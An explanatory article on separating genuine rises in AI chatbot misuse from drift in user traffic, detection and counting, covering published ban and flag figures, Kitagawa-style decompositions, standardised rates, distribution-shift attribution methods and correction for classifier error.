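# Telling a real rise in AI misuse from ordinary drift in user traffic

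## What a misuse count measures, and why it moves

Companies that run AI systems such as chatbots watch their traffic for misuse, meaning uses that break the law or the company's own rules, such as fraud, hacking and sexual images of children. Several publish figures on what they find. A *misuse metric* is any number a company computes from its traffic to track misuse, such as the number of conversations its software flags, accounts it bans or reports it sends to authorities. Regulators, journalists and the companies' own safety staff check these metrics for signs that people are behaving worse. But the metrics also move when the user base grows or changes, when a company launches a feature or rewrites a rule, and when engineers replace the software that does the flagging. Such movement is *drift*. Telling drift apart from worsening behaviour takes some statistics and a lot of knowledge about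 how the company produced the number.

If an AI company reports that flagged conversations rose 50% in a year, the system may have had 50% more users, or the same people may have used it more. Misuse may also have become a larger share of what they do with it. The company may have installed a better detector, hired reviewers who worked through a backlog, or started counting warnings that it left out the year before. Several of these things may have happened at once, some lowering the number while others raised it.

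Real figures can jump much further. Anthropic's web page *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million accounts banned from its Claude chatbot between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million listed for the previous half-year. Anthropic doesn't give the number of users or break down the bans by reason alongside these figures, so an outsider cannot work out how much of the rise is misuse. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes figures required by European law with a *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, which warns that user behaviour, products, policies and measurement methods, among other things, can make one period differ from another.

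### From an act to a published number

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write fake invoices to send to small firms. That conversation is misuse whether or not anybody notices, but it becomes a *flagged* conversation only if something picks it out. Usually that is a classifier, a program that scores text or images for signs of a particular kind of misuse. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude*. In its Digital Services Act report for 2024, OpenAI described other routes: software that compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, reports from users, and human investigators who look for scams.

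The next step is review. As OpenAI described its process in 2024, trained staff typically check the violations that can lead to a user losing their account, while an automated system keeps each account's record, sends warnings and may close the account after repeated misuse. The invoice writer might get a warning or lose the account. If the reviewer thinks the invoices are real, the case is dropped.

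The statistics also depend on how each company counts. In its European figures, OpenAI counts actions, so one item produces two entries if staff both hide it and close the account behind it. It also records warnings to users as suspensions of service. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports for January to June 2026, but these may be about fewer people, since OpenAI can send several reports about one user. Anthropic counts banned accounts, but a banned account is not always a case of misuse. *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as one ground for a ban, alongside repeated violations of the usage policy. Some bans are also mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans.

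Counts of AI harms made outside the companies, too, depend on what is counted and which date is used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) draws on the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection that held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them in October 2025. Counting reports instead of incidents would give a figure more than four times as high. The paper also corrects for the days or months between an event and its report. Bans can lag behind misuse in the same way, so some misuse from the spring can end up in the autumn's figures.

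### The count as a product

Leaving aside the harmless conversations that a classifier flags by mistake, the published count is a product of five factors:

C = U × k × p × s × r

U is the number of users, and k is the number of conversations per user. p is the share of conversations that are misuse, s is the share of that misuse the company catches, and r is the share of caught cases that reach the published figure. r can exceed 1 if one case can produce two entries. The equation is true by definition, so it holds for any company and any period.

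If a company has a million users with ten conversations each, and 0.10% of those conversations involve misuse, there are 10,000 cases of misuse. If the company catches half of them and publishes 60% of those it catches, it publishes 3,000. Each of the other rows in the table shows the same 50% rise in the published count.

| What changed | U | k | p | s | r | Cases of misuse | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
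| Starting year | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.10% | 50% | 60% | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| More users | 1,500,000 | 10 | 0.10% | 50% | 60% | 15,000 | 4,500 |
| More use per user | 1,000,000 | 15 | 0.10% | 50% | 60% | 15,000 | 4,500 |
| More misuse per conversation | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.15% | 50% | 60% | 15,000 | 4,500 |
| Better detection | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.10% | 75% | 60% | 10,000 | 4,500 |
| Fuller reporting | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.10% | 50% | 90% | 10,000 | 4,500 |
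| Twice the users, cleaner use | 2,000,000 | 10 | 0.075% | 50% | 60% | 15,000 | 4,500 |

Because the factors multiply, small changes compound. If each of the five rises by 8.5%, which nobody would notice in any one of them, the count rises by half. Changes can also cancel out. If misuse doubles to 0.20% of conversations while people learn to disguise it so well that the company catches only a quarter, the count stays at 3,000 even though there are now 20,000 cases.

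A company can read U and k from its logs and work out r from its own records, but it can't determine p and s separately from the count. Dividing the published 3,000 by users, conversations per user and the share published gives 0.05%, which is p times s. That result fits misuse in 0.10% of conversations with half of it caught, but also misuse in 0.50% of conversations with a tenth of it caught. To separate p from s, the company needs an independent estimate of how much misuse its detectors miss.

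### Volume, prevalence, exposure and segment

*Volume* is the number of misuse cases, which is 10,000 in the starting year. *Prevalence* is the true share of conversations (or users) that involve misuse, as opposed to the share that the company flags. *Exposure* is the denominator of either share, the total number of users, conversations or messages.

The choice of exposure can greatly change the misuse rate. If 100 accounts produce all 10,000 cases in the example, misuse occurs in 0.10% of conversations but involves only 0.01% of users. Outside a company's own logs, a good denominator may not exist. For self-driving cars, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* divides incidents by the miles that California's motor vehicle agency records. For deepfakes, which nobody licenses, it estimates use much less reliably, from the number of users who have starred the main open-source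 tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, discounted for age.

Social networks worked through this problem before AI companies did. Facebook (2019) argued for prevalence because it covers violating posts that nobody detected or reported. Facebook (2021) noted that over 97% of the hate speech it removed had been found by its systems before any user complained, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure. It also noted that this rate did not measure what the company had missed.

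Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give the definition that the image-sharing site Pinterest uses. For one day, let C_j be the number of times users saw item j, and let Y_j be 1 if the item breaks a given policy and 0 if not. Prevalence is then

θ = Σ C_j Y_j / Σ C_j

or the share of all views that went to violating items. A banned picture that a million people saw weighs a million times as much as one that a single person saw. To estimate θ, Pinterest draws a random sample of items each day, has a language model label them, and reweights the results to represent all views. The site's enforcement software influences which items enter the sample, but the reweighting removes that influence, so a stricter or looser enforcement threshold does not by itself move the estimate.

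Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. They note that many harms go unreported and that some users do not report content they were looking for. The second reason should matter even more in a private chat, where the person misusing the system is often the only one who sees the conversation. Unlike Pinterest's measure, which covers what viewers saw, prevalence for a chatbot describes how people use the system. The victims of fake invoices made with a chatbot never appear in its logs, and the damage may depend on what users do afterwards.

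A *segment* is a group of traffic that the company defines in advance, such as a product, a country, a language or a sign-up period. Pinterest computes the same ratio from the views in each segment. Defining segments in advance matters because an analyst who divides the traffic in enough ways after a surprise will find some group whose ratio went up.

### Four meanings of a real rise

People who say that misuse is "really" rising may mean that its volume is higher (more cases in total) or that its prevalence is higher (a larger share of conversations). In the last row of the table, volume rises from 10,000 to 15,000 cases, but prevalence falls from 0.10% to 0.075% of conversations. Volume on one service is also only part of the total. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes how threat actors may use different AI models at different points in an operation. One company's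 cases can fall because the people behind them moved to a competitor.

A third claim is that the same kinds of users are behaving worse. Overall prevalence can rise without this if traffic shifts toward a group with a higher misuse rate. Suppose misuse runs at 0.05% of conversations in a consumer app, which has three quarters of the traffic, and 0.25% in a service for software developers, which has the rest. Overall prevalence is 0.10%. If the developer service grows until each has half the traffic, overall prevalence becomes 0.15%, again a rise of 50%, even though the rate within each service is unchanged.

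The mix of subjects people discuss and the rate of misuse within each subject can change at the same time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied a related problem, conversations in which an AI system might undermine a user's own judgement, in more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had chosen to rate. The riskier subjects took up a growing share of the conversations, and the rate of problems within those subjects also rose. The increase was gradual, so *Who's in Charge?* rules out the release of a new model as the full explanation. However, it grouped conversations by subject and not by user, so a change in who was discussing those subjects could have produced the same pattern. People who rate conversations are also not typical users.

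Finally, the cases may be more severe. A plain count gives a clumsy spam message the same weight as an attack on a hospital, so severity can rise while every number above stays the same. Evidence on severity tends to come from case studies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, commercial spyware vendors and others. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse", so the collection can help readers judge how bad the worst cases have become but not how many cases there are.

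### Drift can do harm too

If a company gains half a million users who behave exactly like its existing ones, the extra 5,000 cases of misuse still have real victims. Calling the rise drift is a claim about its cause, and the remedy depends on the cause. When the number of users grows but their behaviour stays the same, the safeguards work as well per conversation as before, and the company needs more review staff. If one risky segment is growing, checks on new accounts in that segment may be enough. Worse behaviour among the same kinds of users suggests that they have found a new technique or a gap in the safeguards, so a new safeguard makes sense. If a better detector accounts for the whole rise, the misuse was already happening and the earlier figures were too low.

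The usual sources of drift are these:

- User growth. A company that doubles its users at constant prevalence doubles its cases.
- New kinds of users. Newcomers may want other things than the first enthusiasts did, and the mix of requests can shift a long way: in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that information gathering fell from 22.7% to 11.3% of use.
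- New features. Before Anthropic launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its tests showed that the tool could help people produce and spread spam, and Anthropic built new detection methods ahead of the launch. A launch like that can change the amount of misuse and the share caught in the same week.
- Seasons. If students stop asking for homework help in July, the misuse that remains is a larger share of a smaller total.
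- News and fashions. After a widely reported poisoning, curious people ask a chatbot how the poison works, and a classifier for chemical threats may flag some of them.
- Policy changes. In August 2025, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) named only violations of the usage policy as grounds for a ban. By January 2026 Anthropic also named breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. An outsider cannot tell whether the company had begun to ban people on those grounds or had only begun to mention them.
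- Detector changes. In September 2024 OpenAI announced a moderation model that scored 42% better than its predecessor on an internal test, with much of the gain in languages other than English. Flags on Spanish or Polish conversations could have jumped after such an upgrade with no change in what anyone wrote.

Detector changes also affect figures other than flag counts. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it estimated that customers who broke its rules had brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Anthropic had expanded its detection systems in August and September, and cautioned that the estimate may change as better monitoring uncovers activity it had missed.

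## Splitting a change into who is using the system and how they behave

A company's flag rate (the share of conversations its detectors flag) can rise even if nobody behaves worse. This can happen when traffic shifts toward a riskier segment, as it did from the consumer app to the developer service in the earlier example. Demographers have dealt with the same problem in death rates since at least the 18th century. More people die each year per thousand residents in a town of pensioners than in a town of students, even if people of the same age are equally healthy in both places. To compare the towns, a demographer has to separate the ages of the residents from the risk of death at each age.

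For misuse, segments take the place of age groups. The *mix effect* is the part of a change in a rate that comes from segments growing or shrinking relative to each other. The *within-segment effect* is the part that comes from rates changing within segments, either because users behave differently or because the company changed how it detects misuse.

### The Kitagawa decomposition

The American demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the standard way to calculate the two parts in 1955. Let w_i1 and w_i2 be segment i's share of all conversations in months 1 and 2, and let f_i1 and f_i2 be the number of flags per 10,000 conversations in that segment. The overall flag rate F is the sum of w_i × f_i over all segments. In the symmetric form, which *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) applies to the job market, the change in F is

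F_2 − F_1 = Σ (w_i2 − w_i1) × (f_i1 + f_i2)/2 + Σ (f_i2 − f_i1) × (w_i1 + w_i2)/2

The sum on the left is the mix effect, which adds up each segment's change in share times its average rate. The sum on the right is the within-segment effect, which adds up each segment's change in rate times its average share.

Suppose a company has two products, chat and coding. Coding is flagged more often, and its share of the traffic doubles between the two months.

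| Segment | Share, month 1 | Share, month 2 | Flags per 10,000, month 1 | Flags per 10,000, month 2 | Mix effect | Within-segment effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80% | 60% | 10 | 10 | −0.20 × 10 = −2.0 | 0 |
| Coding | 20% | 40% | 40 | 45 | 0.20 × 42.5 = 8.5 | 5 × 0.30 = 1.5 |
| All traffic | 100% | 100% | 16 | 24 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

The flag rate rose by half, from 16 to 24. Growth in coding use accounts for 6.5 of that increase of 8, and a higher flag rate within coding accounts for only 1.5. A safety team that saw only the total might spend weeks looking for a new attack technique.

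Chat's shrinking share pushes the overall flag rate up, because chat has a lower flag rate than coding, but the −2.0 in its row makes it look as if the shift held the rate down. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (Zhou, Janzing and colleagues, 2026), which explains changes in business figures at Amazon, avoids this problem by comparing each segment's rate with the overall rate at the start. Chat then contributes −0.20 × (10 − 16) = 1.2 and coding contributes 0.20 × (40 − 16) = 4.8, so both push the rate up.

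These two figures add up to a mix effect of 6, not 6.5, because Zhou and colleagues calculate the effect of the change in mix at the old rates. Coding's share grew by 0.20 while its rate grew by 5, and the product of the two, 1 flag per 10,000, comes from both changes together. An analyst can report it separately as an interaction, which gives a mix effect of 6, a within-segment effect of 1 and an interaction of 1. Kitagawa's symmetric formula adds half of the interaction to each of the other two effects. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) describes an ordered version of her method, which measures the change in mix at the old rates and the change in rates at the new mix. That version adds the whole interaction to the within-segment effect, which becomes 2.

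In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a regression form of the same idea. Economists often use it to study pay gaps between men and women, according to *Causal Machine Learning for Moderation Effects* (2024). The analyst fits a line to each month's data instead of filling in a table of segments, so the method can take in many traits at once, including continuous ones such as the age of an account:

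F_2 − F_1 = Σ (x_j2 − x_j1) × b_j1 + Σ x_j2 × (b_j2 − b_j1) + (a_2 − a_1)

Here x_j1 and x_j2 are the averages of trait j in the two months, b_j1 and b_j2 are how much the flag rate rises per unit of that trait, and a_1 and a_2 are the fitted rates when every trait is zero. The example has one trait, x, which is 1 for a coding conversation and 0 for a chat. The fitted line is 10 + 30x in month 1 and 10 + 35x in month 2, and the average of x rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The mix effect is 0.2 × 30 = 6 and the within-segment effect is 0.4 × 5 = 2, as in the ordered version.

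A regression can handle more traits than a table can, but it is reliable only if the line fits the data. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran a simulation in which a straight line fitted the data badly. The Oaxaca-Blinder method gave the lowest importance to the variable that mattered most by the researchers' own measure.

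### Standardised rates and Simpson's paradox

A monthly report often needs a single series instead of a split. To produce one by direct standardisation, the analyst fixes a mix and applies each month's rates to it. In the example, last month's mix and this month's rates give 0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × 45 = 17. The flag rate rose from 16 to 17 on a constant mix, while the raw rate rose from 16 to 24.

If the analyst instead fixes the average of the two mixes (70% chat and 30% coding), the standardised rate rises from 19 to 20.5. This increase of 1.5 equals Kitagawa's within-segment effect. *Same mortality change, different life expectancy change* (2026) points out that the two always agree when the average mix is the standard.

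Indirect standardisation does the reverse, applying last month's rates to this month's mix. If only the mix had changed, the company should expect a flag rate of 0.60 × 10 + 0.40 × 40 = 22. The actual rate of 24 is 1.09 times as high. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, trace both methods to the actuary F. G. P. Neison, who apparently worked them out over Christmas 1843 to rebut a rival's comparison of English districts. The indirect method is practical because the analyst needs only the total number of flags this month, not how many came from each segment. It is a poor basis for a long chart, though, because each month's expected rate depends on that month's mix, so the ratios for March and October are not strictly comparable.

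A directly standardised series becomes outdated as the traffic mix changes. If a company keeps using its January 2025 mix and coding later grows to most of its traffic, the series no longer reflects its current users. The company can update the standard every year and publish one overlapping month under both the old and new standards.

The mix effect can be large enough to reverse a trend, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose the rate had fallen by a tenth in both products, from 10 to 9 in chat and from 40 to 36 in coding, while coding grew as before. The overall rate would still have risen by 24%, from 16 to 19.8. Kitagawa's formula gives a mix effect of 5.7 and a within-segment effect of −1.9, so the safeguards may have been working well even though the overall rate rose. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) describes a case from computer operations in which the share of successful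 requests improved in each of two data centres but fell overall, because requests to the less reliable centre had grown from 20 to 100.

### Users with no earlier counterpart

Kitagawa's formula requires a rate for every segment in both months. Suppose that in month 3 the company launches an image editor, which takes 10% of the traffic and draws 100 flags per 10,000 conversations. Chat falls to 50% of the traffic and coding stays at 40%, with their rates unchanged at 10 and 45. The overall rate rises from 24 to 33. The image editor had no rate in month 2, and if an analyst enters zero for it, the formula gives a mix effect of 4 and a within-segment effect of 5. More than half of the rise then looks like worse behaviour within segments, although the rates for chat and coding did not change.

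The same gap appears even without a launch when a company divides traffic by many traits. If it uses product, country, language and account age, many combinations will occur in only one of the two months.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, get around this by comparing behaviour only among the kinds of people who are present in both periods. They designed the method to explain why a prediction model makes more errors on new data than on its training data. It works for any average over individual records, however, so a flag can take the place of an error:

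1. Calculate the flag rate in each month.
2. Pool the conversations from both months, and train a classifier to guess from the recorded traits which month a conversation comes from.
3. Weight each conversation by the estimated probability that it came from the *other* month, after correcting for any difference in the size of the two samples. A conversation of a kind that occurs in only one month gets a weight of zero. The weighted conversations make up the *shared population*.
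4. Calculate the flag rate of the shared population twice, once from the month 2 conversations and once from the month 3 conversations.
5. Put the four rates in order and subtract each from the next.

If a(x) and b(x) are the shares of conversations with traits x in the old and new months, their share of the shared population is proportional to a(x) × b(x) / (a(x) + b(x)). In the image editor example, this gives 58% chat, 42% coding and no image editing.

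| Population | Behaviour | Flags per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in month 2 | Month 2 | 24.0 |
| Shared population | Month 2 | 24.8 |
| Shared population | Month 3 | 24.8 |
| Everyone in month 3 | Month 3 | 33.0 |

The shared population has the same flag rate in both months, so the within-segment effect is correctly zero. The rise from 24.8 to 33.0 comes mostly from the image editor. No calculation can determine whether the people using it behave worse than they did before, because there is no earlier data to compare. A company that finds a large figure for a new segment like this has to read a sample of the new conversations.

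Cai and colleagues tested the method on changes they had created themselves. They trained a model on US census data from people aged 25 or under to predict whether a person has a job, then applied it to the whole population. The method correctly attributed 17.2 percentage points of the lost accuracy to people unlike those in the training data and almost nothing to anything else. In another test, the training data included older people, but too few. The method attributed 5.2 points to people who were rare in the training data and 2.0 points to familiar but difficult cases that had become more common.

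The method compares two periods at a time and fails if they have no kinds of users in common. A bank's analysts may prefer a version with named segments. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) studies why a credit score gets worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones. It sets aside loan products found only in the old data or only in the new data, adjusts for changes in the mix of the other products, and treats the remaining decline as a real fall in performance. A misuse report could do the same with products and countries, and readers could follow it without knowing about classifiers.

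### Swapping causes one at a time

Most rises have more than two causes. A company may gain users in new countries, those users may prefer other products, and people using each product may behave differently from last month. *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) treats each of these links as a separate mechanism. The analyst first draws a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Here the arrows might run from country to product, and from both to whether a conversation is flagged. The mechanisms are each country's share of conversations, how often people in each country choose each product, and how often each combination of country and product leads to a flag.

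To measure the contributions, the analyst starts with last month's mechanisms, replaces them one by one with this month's, and recalculates the overall flag rate after each swap. The result depends on the order of the swaps. The chat and coding example has two mechanisms, the mix of segments and the flag rates within them. Swapping the mix first raises the overall rate from 16 to 22, and swapping the within-segment rates then raises it to 24, so the mix contributes 6 and the within-segment rates contribute 2. Swapping the within-segment rates first raises the overall rate from 16 to 17, and swapping the mix then raises it to 24, so the mix contributes 7 and the within-segment rates contribute 1.

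Budhathoki and colleagues deal with this by using the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group of cooperating players. Each mechanism gets its average contribution over all possible orders:

φ_j = Σ [V(T with j) − V(T)] / (n × number of sets the size of T)

The sum runs over every set T of mechanisms that leaves out j, including the empty set. V(T) is the change in the flag rate after swapping in only the mechanisms in T, n is the number of mechanisms, and the count of sets covers only those that leave out j. In the example, the mix gets (6 + 7)/2 = 6.5 and the rates get (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. With two mechanisms, the Shapley value is the Kitagawa decomposition. The analyst must evaluate eight combinations for three mechanisms and more than a million for twenty, so larger problems need approximations.

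In *Why did the Model Fail?* (2023), Zhang, Singh and colleagues adapted the method to prediction models that get worse in a new setting. They trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care from the records of hospitals in the American Midwest, then applied it to hospitals in the South. They had deliberately removed older patients from the Midwestern data, and the method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. When they added older patients back, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. The rest of the attribution is harder to judge because nobody knows the true causes of the remaining difference. On images of possible tumours from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the lost accuracy to differences in the images and little to changes in how the images related to the diagnosis, which agrees with earlier research on the same images.

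The split also depends on the causal graph. Zhang and colleagues describe two imaginary situations in which a model's performance changes by exactly the same amount, but the arrow between two variables points in opposite directions, so the change is attributed to a different variable in each. The same problem arises with misuse. A boom in software work may bring more people to the coding product, where a certain share of conversations always gets flagged. Or more people who want to write malware may arrive and choose the coding product because it suits them. The overall flag rate can rise by the same amount either way, but the first case calls for more reviewers and the second for an investigation. Observational data generally can't establish the arrow's direction, so someone who knows the service has to decide.

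Zhang and colleagues also assume that the analyst has recorded every relevant variable, and that everything seen in the new period also occurred in the old one. The image editor breaks the second assumption. Cai and colleagues' shared population works better in that case, but their comparison only separates changes in traits from changes in behaviour given those traits, and cannot rank five different causes.

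Feng and colleagues rank individual variables without needing a full causal graph, and put confidence intervals around the results. They studied a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy fell from 70% among patients in general to 53% among those with heart failure. A simple check didn't help explain the fall, because it found that nearly every variable differed between the two groups. Using their new method, they attributed most of the fall to the mix of patients, and within that to two diagnoses related to drugs and mental health. Doctors at the hospital found this plausible, as more than 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. The researchers also studied a model of health insurance whose accuracy fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana. There, the main cause was that people's traits, above all income,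 were related differently to their insurance in the two states.

The intervals for the hospital were too wide to show which of the two diagnoses mattered more. Chance also affects counts of misuse flags. If the coding product had 10,000 conversations a month, a rise from 40 to 45 flags could easily be chance, because the difference between two such counts typically varies by about 9. With a million conversations a month, the counts would be 4,000 and 4,500, and chance alone would very rarely produce a gap of 500. The noise is larger when flags cluster in a few accounts.

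### Metric trees, system maps and counterfactual tests

Methods from 2025 and 2026 are meant to make this analysis fast enough for daily use and to include faults in the data. Zhou and colleagues start from metric trees, which companies already use widely. The root of the tree is the figure of interest, and the analyst uses its definition to break it down into sums, products and averages. The method then divides the change in that figure among the branches, so that the contributions at each level add up exactly to the total change.

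Suppose the company in the example also grew from 1,000,000 to 1,200,000 conversations a month, and its monthly flags rose from 1,600 to 2,880. Under Zhou and colleagues' rules, 480 of the 1,280 additional flags come from the extra conversations, counted at the new flag rate, and 800 come from the higher flag rate. Those 800 divide into 600 from the change in mix and 200 from higher rates within segments, a breakdown a manager can read without training in statistics.

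The weakness of a plain tree is that it treats the branches as independent. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, revenue was the price times the number of units sold, and the price influenced how many units people bought. When only the price changed, the plain tree gave units sold as the cause. Their remedy is to learn from the old period how sales respond to price, predict sales at the new price, and count only the departure from that prediction as a change in sales:

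contribution of sales = (actual sales − sales predicted from the new price) × new price

Across 100 simulated runs of each case, the new method came close to the truth. The Shapley method did about as well when only the price had changed and worse when both had. Zhou and colleagues argue that the Shapley value averages over orders that cannot happen, such as customers reacting to a price before it changes. They are partly criticizing their own earlier work, since Janzing and Patrick Blöbaum co-wrote both papers. Amazon now uses the new method on more than 130 metrics, and one analysis took 1.6 seconds on a laptop, about 400 times faster than the Shapley method. The Shapley method also needed more data. Its month-to-month results were too noisy to use, so the comparisons on real vendors covered whole years.

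For misuse, I would not expect one order to be right every time.

If a marketing campaign brings in new users, they arrive before they act, so it makes sense to swap the mix first. If news of a weak safeguard attracts abusers, the opportunity for misuse comes before the change in mix. When the order is unclear, the company can publish the range of results from the different orders, which is 1 to 2 flags per 10,000 for the within-segment effect in the example.

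Other causes lie in the company's own systems. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a map of everything that can change a metric, with one layer for the whole system, one for the parts of each subsystem and one for the outside world. When a metric changes, the analyst finds the subsystem where the change began, then looks inside it for a fault such as a failed job or a stale table. The analyst looks for an outside cause only if the change traces back to the point where data enters the system. The search can also end in "cannot determine" if no known outside factor explains the change. That would be a useful entry in a misuse report, but the paper offers only an invented example, and no experiments had yet been run.

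*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), by Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues from the same group, uses data from a music streaming service, where a model predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less, or because a failure in the data pipeline replaces some listening figures with zeros. The two look alike in the data, but only people who are really listening less are more likely to cancel. Leest and colleagues created both situations and tried to estimate the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. The table gives the average error of three approaches.

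| What had changed | Assume nothing changed | Assume the users changed | Assume the recording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each approach worked when its assumption was right. When both things had changed, either assumption gave a worse estimate than doing nothing. An AI company faces the same risk if, for instance, a bug deletes the country from some of its logs. The "unknown country" segment then appears to grow, and the decomposition shows a mix effect caused by the bug rather than by any change in users.

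To address this, Leest and colleagues take old data with known answers, reproduce the recording fault in it, reweight it to match the new users, and run the model on the result. They tested the method on twelve public datasets in which they had planted missing values, so they knew what the faults were. Its estimates of the F1 score were off by an average of 2.6 points out of 100, compared with 4.0 for reweighting alone and 4.8 for assuming no change. In a twelve-week trial on the streaming data, the method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled for reasons that the recorded traits did not capture.

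### Where the split can mislead

The results of all these methods depend on how the analyst divides users into segments. Suppose the company in the example splits its coding users by account age and finds that established accounts draw 30 flags per 10,000 conversations and new accounts draw 80, in both months. New accounts produced 20% of coding conversations in month 1 and 30% in month 2, which gives the observed coding rates of 40 and 45. With chat, established coding accounts and new coding accounts as the three segments, the mix effect is 8 and the within-segment effect is zero, so the apparent evidence of worse behaviour disappears even though the logs are the same.

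Keiding and Clayton retell a case from 1882 in which the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard found that this kind of choice could reverse a conclusion. Between 1815 and 1870, 341 Danish doctors died. At the death rates of other Danish men their age, 301 would have died, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. But doctors spent about 80% of those years in Copenhagen and the provincial towns, where death rates were higher. Westergaard calculated that 392 would have died at the rates for men their age in the same type of district, which made the doctors look healthy. He advised dividing the data until further division no longer changes the result. This is a good check for a misuse report, though the segments soon become too small to measure.

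A more sophisticated description of the users doesn't remove the problem. Cai and colleagues studied a model that classifies satellite images, and compared ordinary training with a technique designed to make the model represent old and new images similarly. With ordinary training, 7.4 percentage points of lost accuracy came from the mix of images and almost none from a change in how images related to their labels. With the technique, the mix accounted for 1.7 points and the changed relationship for 5.3. The technique had mostly moved the loss from one source to the other, and the model was no better overall.

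The within-segment effect includes differences in traits that nobody recorded. Cai and colleagues showed this by leaving education out of a model that predicts employment. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to have more schooling. Their method attributed 6.3 percentage points of the fall to a changed relationship between people's traits and their employment, as if similar people behaved differently in the two states. After they added education and retrained the model, it was 70% accurate in Maryland as well. An AI company often doesn't know its users' ages, occupations or reasons for signing up, so it should describe a within-segment effect as "not explained by the segments we used" rather than as worse behaviour.

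A hidden trait can also mask a real rise in misuse. In the example, chat's flag rate stayed at 10. If half of the month 2 conversations came from harmless newcomers with a rate of 5, the other half had a rate of 15, which would mean existing users were misusing chat 50% more than before. Tracking cohorts (groups of users who joined in the same period) would reveal this.

Abusers can also move between segments, unlike people in a death register, who can't switch age groups. Suppose the company has a million conversations in month 1, with 800 flagged in each product, and stricter checks in chat drive some abusers to the coding product. If 200 flagged conversations move, the rate per 10,000 conversations falls from 10 to 7.5 in chat and rises from 40 to about 50 in coding, while the total stays at 16. The team responsible for coding sees a 25% surge, and the team responsible for chat may think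 it has reduced abuse when the abusers have only switched products. Looking at all the segments together shows that the two changes cancel out.

The split is harder to interpret when misusers move into a segment and make it grow. If banned users come back through hundreds of new accounts, the new-account segment grows while its misuse rate stays as high as usual. Kitagawa's formula then gives a large mix effect, which a reader could mistake for harmless growth even though banned users caused it. Segmenting by something users can't easily change, such as the product where an account first signed up, is safer than segmenting by the product or country they appear to be using today. But this also fails when people open new accounts, so a company needs a way to link accounts run by the same person or group before it attributes a rise to newcomers.

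## Correcting for a classifier that makes mistakes

Splitting a rise between the mix of users and their behaviour assumes that each segment's flag rate is its true rate of misuse. But a classifier misses some misuse and flags some harmless conversations, and either error rate can change from month to month. A company that wants the true prevalence has to estimate both error rates and correct for them.

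### From the flag rate back to prevalence

*Sensitivity* (s) is the share of true misuse that a classifier flags, and the *false positive rate* (f) is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. If p is prevalence, the measured rate m is

m = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Here s × p is the share of conversations that the classifier correctly flags as misuse, and f × (1 − p) is the share that it flags by mistake.

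Suppose 0.10% of a million monthly conversations involve misuse, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. In month 2 the false positive rate rises to 0.10% and nothing else changes.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of misuse | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Misuse flagged | 800 | 800 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 500 | 1,000 |
| All flags | 1,300 | 1,800 |
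| Measured rate | 0.13% | 0.18% |

The measured rate rises by 38% with no new misuse. The share of harmless conversations the classifier gets right falls only from 99.95% to 99.90%, a difference that a routine accuracy test could easily miss.

False positives matter this much because harmless conversations outnumber misuse by 999 to 1. Raising the false positive rate by a hundredth of a percentage point adds 100 flags, as many as raising sensitivity by 10 percentage points. Dobi and colleagues, who run the prevalence system at Pinterest, write the relative error of the measured rate as roughly f/p − (1 − s + f), where f is the false positive rate, p is the true prevalence and s is the sensitivity. Poor sensitivity can lower the measured rate by at most 100%, but f/p grows without limit as misuse gets rarer. With month 1's error rates, the measured rate is too high when prevalence is below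 0.25% and too low when it is above that.

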